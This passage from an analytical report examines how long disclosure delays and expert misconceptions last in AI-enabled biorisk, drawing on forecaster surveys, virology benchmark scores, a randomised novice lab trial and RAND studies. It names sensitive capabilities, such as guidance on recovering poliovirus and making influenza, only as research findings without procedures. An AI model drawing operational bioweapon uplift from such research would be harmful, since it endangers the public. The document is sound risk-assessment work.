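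With WannaCry, this happened even though the repair came first. The attack came two months after Microsoft's patch, longer than the 45 days that the software convention allows for installation. One famous attack can't establish how quickly attackers usually move, since cases where everyone patched in time don't make the news.

Suppose that users install a patch at a constant rate, taking 30 days on average. After 45 days, 22% would still be exposed. If the average were 60 days, 47% would be. A longer wait before publishing details would protect more of these users, but only from attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the patch itself. In open-source software, anyone can read the patch as soon as the maintainer adds it.

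AI is likely to make it harder for defenders to patch flaws in time. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws. They also lead to more patches, so network operators have more to test and install. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, users have no reason to hurry to update, but an attacker who uses a model to compare the old and new versions may see at once what changed.

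Coordinated disclosure still makes sense for individual flaws despite the backlog, because publishing the details of thousands of unfixed flaws would give attackers a list that most maintainers could not work through in years.

### What carries over to biology

In biology, too, the value of a delay depends on whether the flaw is repaired before someone else rediscovers it, but nobody knows either rate well. The 95% and 8% calculated above for ten months of secrecy were not meant for biology, and the Paraphrase team's chance of remaining the only group with its finding could be between those figures or outside them. An expert could have repeated the experiment quickly, so rediscovery depended mostly on someone thinking of it.

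Repairs to screening software are much like the repairs companies make to their own code. A deadline like the one Arora and colleagues describe could work well here, because the software's makers have shown that they can patch quickly. The workload was also manageable, since the screening companies had one weakness to study rather than 5,000 reports.

The rediscovery rate matters little in a 90-day window, but it is decisive for slow defences such as vaccines and drugs. Suppose a defence takes three years on average and the finder stays silent until it is ready. If rediscovery takes four months on average, defenders would finish first only 10% of the time. At RAND's rate, they would finish first 85% of the time. Biologists don't know the rate in their field, so anyone who supports years of secrecy about a virus is implicitly betting that it is low.

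A deadline would also do less good than it does in software, where it can embarrass a company into assigning more engineers. A clinical trial cannot be run in 90 days, even under public pressure. Public knowledge might still speed up the work by attracting money and researchers, which would be hard to do in secret.

An attacker who learns of a software flaw may be able to use it the same day, whereas someone who rediscovers a biological finding still has to make the agent, get it to work and deliver it. Commey makes a similar distinction between having a capability and being able to use it. These extra steps favour defenders, because what matters is when someone could cause harm, and in biology that may be months or years after rediscovery. A short delay is therefore less necessary, since publication would not lead to an attack the next day, but a long delay is more likely to succeed.

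Biologists don't yet have a rate for how often separate teams find the same weakness, but they could begin to measure it. If an office like the coordinator in the 2024 early-warning plan received confidential reports, it could record how often separate teams reported the same weakness and how much time passed between their reports. Even a few dozen reports would be a better guide than a figure borrowed from software.

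## How long misconceptions last, and in which direction they err

When a finding stays private or goes unread, people keep making decisions based on beliefs it contradicts. The harm depends on how long those beliefs last and whether they overstate or understate the risk. Most of the useful evidence concerns AI and biology, where researchers have asked experts to predict test results and then compared the predictions with the actual results.

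### What a measurement would need

To time a misconception, a researcher needs the date of the finding (*t*₁), the date the public heard of it (*t*₃), and repeated surveys of the same people's beliefs. Let *t*₅ be the date by which most of those people have dropped the false belief. The time it lasted then has two parts:

*t*₅ − *t*₁ = (*t*₃ − *t*₁) + (*t*₅ − *t*₃).

A misconception can last through the disclosure lag, when the finding is still unpublished, and continue after publication. Suppose a company finds in January that its model can plan a certain experiment and publishes the result in June, but surveys show that most biologists doubt it until the following March. The misconception lasted 14 months, five before publication and nine after. A rule requiring immediate publication would have addressed only the first five months.

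A wrong forecast is also different from a misconception. Someone who said in 2024 that no model would plan the experiment before 2030 made a bad forecast if a model did so in 2025. They hold a misconception only if, once the evidence exists, they still believe no model can do it. Surveys usually ask about the future, so they reveal bad forecasts much more often than misconceptions.

### A forecast that was wrong within months

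The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

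Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI, assuming that tests in early 2026 had confirmed them. One was AI matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
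| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking, restrictions on open models, and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, so it does not show how much the same measures would reduce the 1.5% figure.

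Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, two to five months after they answered, the Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched that team. The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late. According to the Institute, AI had probably reached another of the 13 milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

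The low starting estimate partly reflected this expectation. If someone estimates the overall risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% once AI reaches the milestone, they can give at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5) that AI will reach it in time. With a higher chance, that scenario alone would push their total above 0.3%. Medians from a group need not obey this rule exactly, but people who had expected the milestone by early 2026 should have given a higher starting estimate.

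### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists. The questions concern practical problems when an experiment goes wrong, and many combine text with an image. The designers tried to make the answers hard to find by web search. Virologists provided a human comparison by answering questions from their own subfields that they had not written or reviewed.

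*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, a commentary that AI Frontiers published alongside the results on 22 April 2025, gives the share of experts that each model outperformed.

| Model | Experts it outperformed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% |
| o1 | 89% |
| o3 | 95% |

Some of these models were already public when the Institute's participants answered the survey, so anyone who believed then that public models were worse than most virologists at such questions was wrong about the present as well as the future. The survey had no question about this, so its results can't show how many participants believed it.

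Silence could have caused some of this error. TIME reports that the forecasters did not know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio was testing models for the ability they were asked about. Many would presumably have given earlier dates if they had seen even preliminary scores. The published accounts do not include the date when SecureBio first had convincing results, so the length of the silence is unknown.

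*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report from November, gives results for a newer SecureBio test about human pathogens. The median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field, while every model the developer tested scored between 48.3% and 61%. By late 2026, evidence against the belief that experts usually beat the best models on such questions had been public for about a year and a half.

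### How a test score became a risk estimate

The virology result corrected a complacent belief, but some people drew alarming conclusions it did not support. AI Frontiers claimed that public models with virologists' skills raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people would have those skills instead of a few hundred. The claim assumes an untrained person with a chatbot can do much of what a virologist can, and a multiple-choice test cannot show that.

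TIME reported on the Institute's survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI reached the milestone, and the headline combined that forecast with a later test result showing that it had. But the experts had answered before seeing the result. Someone who learns that AI has passed a test five years early might conclude that the world is more dangerous, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. The Institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again.

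A later survey hints at what they might have answered. After August 2025, when the virology result had been public for months, the Institute asked a different group a similar question about 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The comparison is rough because the groups differed and companies had added safeguards in the meantime, but it gives no sign that expert opinion moved to 1.5% once AI passed the test.

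### What novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models' knowledge helped people do the work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

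Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

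| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecasters' median expectation | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, whereas the first panel had underestimated how soon AI would match experts at answering questions on the virology test.

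Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The virology questions use technical language that experts know, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

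### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to show that AI was useless. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' success rates almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

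Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that 150 participants would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI reached the required standard in the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. The best interpretation is that AI gave a modest benefit of uncertain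 size.

The trial is also weak evidence of what a serious attacker could do, even with the same models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be in reality. But eight weeks may be too short for a determined person, and someone with biological training might get more from the models than a beginner could.

The result also doesn't show what the models of 2026 can do. GPT-5, the newest model that participants used for any length of time, arrived two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and people's skill at using them will all improve. Anyone who cites the 5.2% in late 2026 as proof that current models give novices no help makes two mistakes, because the trial didn't test those models and didn't prove this even for the models of 2025.

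### How forecasters took the correction

The forecasts in the trial table come from a second Forecasting Research Institute study, which surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they were told the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the virologists made the least accurate forecasts.

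| Median forecast of core-task success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Everyone surveyed | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Virologists overestimated beginners even without AI, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard the basics are. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the ranking is tentative.

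Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the trial's results. They estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change is small in absolute terms, but it cuts the estimate by a third. A forecaster could also have had good reasons for changing little, since beginners with chatbots are only one possible source of an outbreak, alongside laboratory accidents, trained scientists and state programmes. Participants lowered their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, as someone who understood the limits of the trial would.

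Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 produced different results. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. This is a little odd, since before seeing the real results the same group had expected 27% to succeed with AI but put the risk at 0.3%. One explanation is that the forecasters cared most about the ratio between the two groups' success rates, which was fivefold in the imagined trial and only about twofold in their forecast.

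The second survey is good evidence that experts respond to a clear result, but weaker evidence of how much they respond to the trial itself, because participants also saw one another's forecasts and some may have moved toward the group. This could also explain why their estimates ended up closer together.

The three months between surveys don't measure how long a misconception lasts, because the participants had no chance to correct themselves until the researchers showed them the result. Finding out whether the correction lasted would take a third survey, perhaps a year later.

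The correction may also have gone too far. After learning the results, the median participant expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI performance on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations. If AI's help in the laboratory improves as quickly, people who overestimated the risk in 2025 could be underestimating it a year later.

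### Learning from experience and from being told

In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues also asked participants in weeks two and eight how helpful they thought AI was. Those who had AI rated it less helpful by week eight, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Using the models seems to have corrected people's expectations within six weeks, or even overcorrected them, since the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Lack of access had the opposite effect. These expectations were about help with laboratory work, not weapons, and most participants were undergraduates. Still, the result is one reason to expect that people who only hear about a restricted model will overestimate it.

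Psychological research on corrections offers less direct evidence. People who accept that a claim was false often keep relying on it when they reason about the same events, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The experiments often use short invented news stories, so they cannot show how many months a false belief about AI would last among officials or biologists. They do suggest that a survey should test how people reason as well as whether they can repeat the correction.

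### RAND's null result of January 2024

A finding can also mislead people who still rely on it after newer models have replaced the ones it describes. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study of whether AI helped people plan such attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 15 teams of three people seven weeks to write a plan for one of four imaginary groups, such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 could also use one of two language models.

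Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for both biological and operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both parts to work, the overall score was the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores' product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

There was no statistically significant difference between the plans made with AI and those made without it. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. With so few teams, a modest benefit from AI would have been hard to detect. The report also stated that the models dated from summer 2023 and that the study had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful.

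Those limits were easy to leave out of a short summary. RAND announced the study to policy readers in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). By March, Walsh (2024) had objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its results when it concluded that language models do not make a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups more likely. The study had compared written plans, and failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. This error therefore began with publication, and earlier disclosure would not have prevented it.

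Other assessments soon pointed the other way. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a comment in *Nature*, calls for safeguards. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quotes a 2025 OpenAI warning that models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran) reports that several leading developers had concluded that their models, without safeguards, might help a novice make a biological weapon.

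RAND also published a paper that directly challenged reassuring safety tests. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and on RAND's website on 31 December, almost two years after the null result.

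### Whether people went on citing it as current

There is only limited evidence that specialists kept treating the 2024 study as conclusive about new models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review posted that December, described the existing research as immature and often speculative. In a later version, Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues still held that current models posed no immediate risk. They based that conclusion on the whole literature, and the review also called for better tests.

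After developers changed their assessments in 2025, specialists mostly cited the RAND study for its method. Righetti used its expert panel as an example of how to judge whether AI-assisted attack plans were good enough to be worrying. In 2026, Hong and colleagues listed it among studies that tested planning on paper instead of laboratory work. Neither treated it as evidence about the latest models. Journalists or officials may have read it less carefully and been slower to notice that the result was out of date.

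It is also unclear when the reassuring belief became false. Brent and McKelvey judged the quality of the instructions that models gave in conversations and did not test whether novices could follow them. They argued that people overrate tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, and cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives despite the complex chemistry.

The novice trial partly supports both sides of that argument. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so written guidance was not enough for most people. But five of those nine had no AI, and many more people than expected managed to grow cells, which biologists had thought depended heavily on tacit knowledge.

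Someone who relied on the RAND study in summer 2025 to say that AI did little to help novices in the laboratory would have been citing old evidence, but the trial then under way suggests that the claim was roughly right. A researcher who counted every late citation of the study as a misconception would therefore overestimate how common the misconception was, even though outdated evidence and false beliefs often go together.

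### Why risk estimates are harder to correct

A test can contradict a belief about how a model scores or how many novices complete a task, but epidemics are too rare for a test to do the same for an estimate of their yearly risk. Even ten years without an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between an estimate of 1.5% a year and one of 0.3%. The chance of seeing none in that time is about 86% (0.985¹⁰) if the true risk is 1.5%, and about 97% if it is 0.3%.

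The individual estimates are just as uncertain. Righetti, later a senior author of the novice trial, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. He multiplied figures such as the number of people with the skills, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack would spread. His central estimate rose from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passed two thresholds, but the range around the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1% and 0.6%.

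One of his thresholds was a trial in which AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. The 2025 trial found no such gain, though its confidence interval includes one. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the interval's upper limit of 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. But the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza, so even a gain of that size would not have met the threshold. The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had crossed the threshold, but a firm answer would require a larger trial.

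People can therefore disagree widely about the risk without any of them holding a misconception in the sense used here. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes experts as still hotly debating the size of the risk in August 2026. No published result comes close to settling that debate, so it is not a sign that one side had missed a decisive publication.

### Direction and duration

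The beliefs that evidence can contradict show errors in both directions.

| Belief | Direction of error | Evidence against it | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists still outperform public models on laboratory questions | Complacent | Virology test, April 2025 | Wrong while the first panel was answering, from December 2024 |
| About a quarter of novices with mid-2025 models can complete the core tasks | Alarmed | Novice trial | 180 days from the trial's end to publication |
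| RAND's study shows that AI does not add to the risk | Complacent | The study's own stated limits | In circulation within two months of publication |

The 180 days from 22 August 2025 to 18 February 2026 are an upper limit on how long the result was known but undisclosed, since the researchers needed some of that time to analyse the samples. The delay mattered because AI capabilities change quickly. By the time the public could read the trial, its main models were several months out of date, so readers could easily replace an alarmed belief about 2025 models with a complacent one about 2026 models.

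Forecasters tended to underrate what models know and overrate what beginners can do with that knowledge. One person can easily make both errors. Publishing a test score corrects the first but may encourage the second, as the fivefold increase in estimated pandemic risk based on the virology test suggests. A company that reports such a score could reduce the second error by stating in the same paragraph whether anyone has tested people using the model, and with what result.

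None of these studies measured how long a misconception about AI and biology lasted. The first panel's members answered before the virology result came out, and the second group's follow-up recorded only their immediate reaction to the trial. Neither survey covered the general public or government officials, whose beliefs matter most to the argument that voters and lawmakers need early disclosure. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an older forecasting tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did. The tournament's questions were different from the surveys', so researchers can't use it to track how beliefs changed.

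A regularly surveyed panel could fill this gap cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* mentions plans for a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress. Measuring how long misconceptions last would also require questions about the present, such as whether the best public model outscores the median virologist today. If the same people answered every three months, researchers could date a change in majority opinion to within about three months. Including legislators' staff and members of the public would show whether findings that specialists absorb in weeks take years to reach everyone else.
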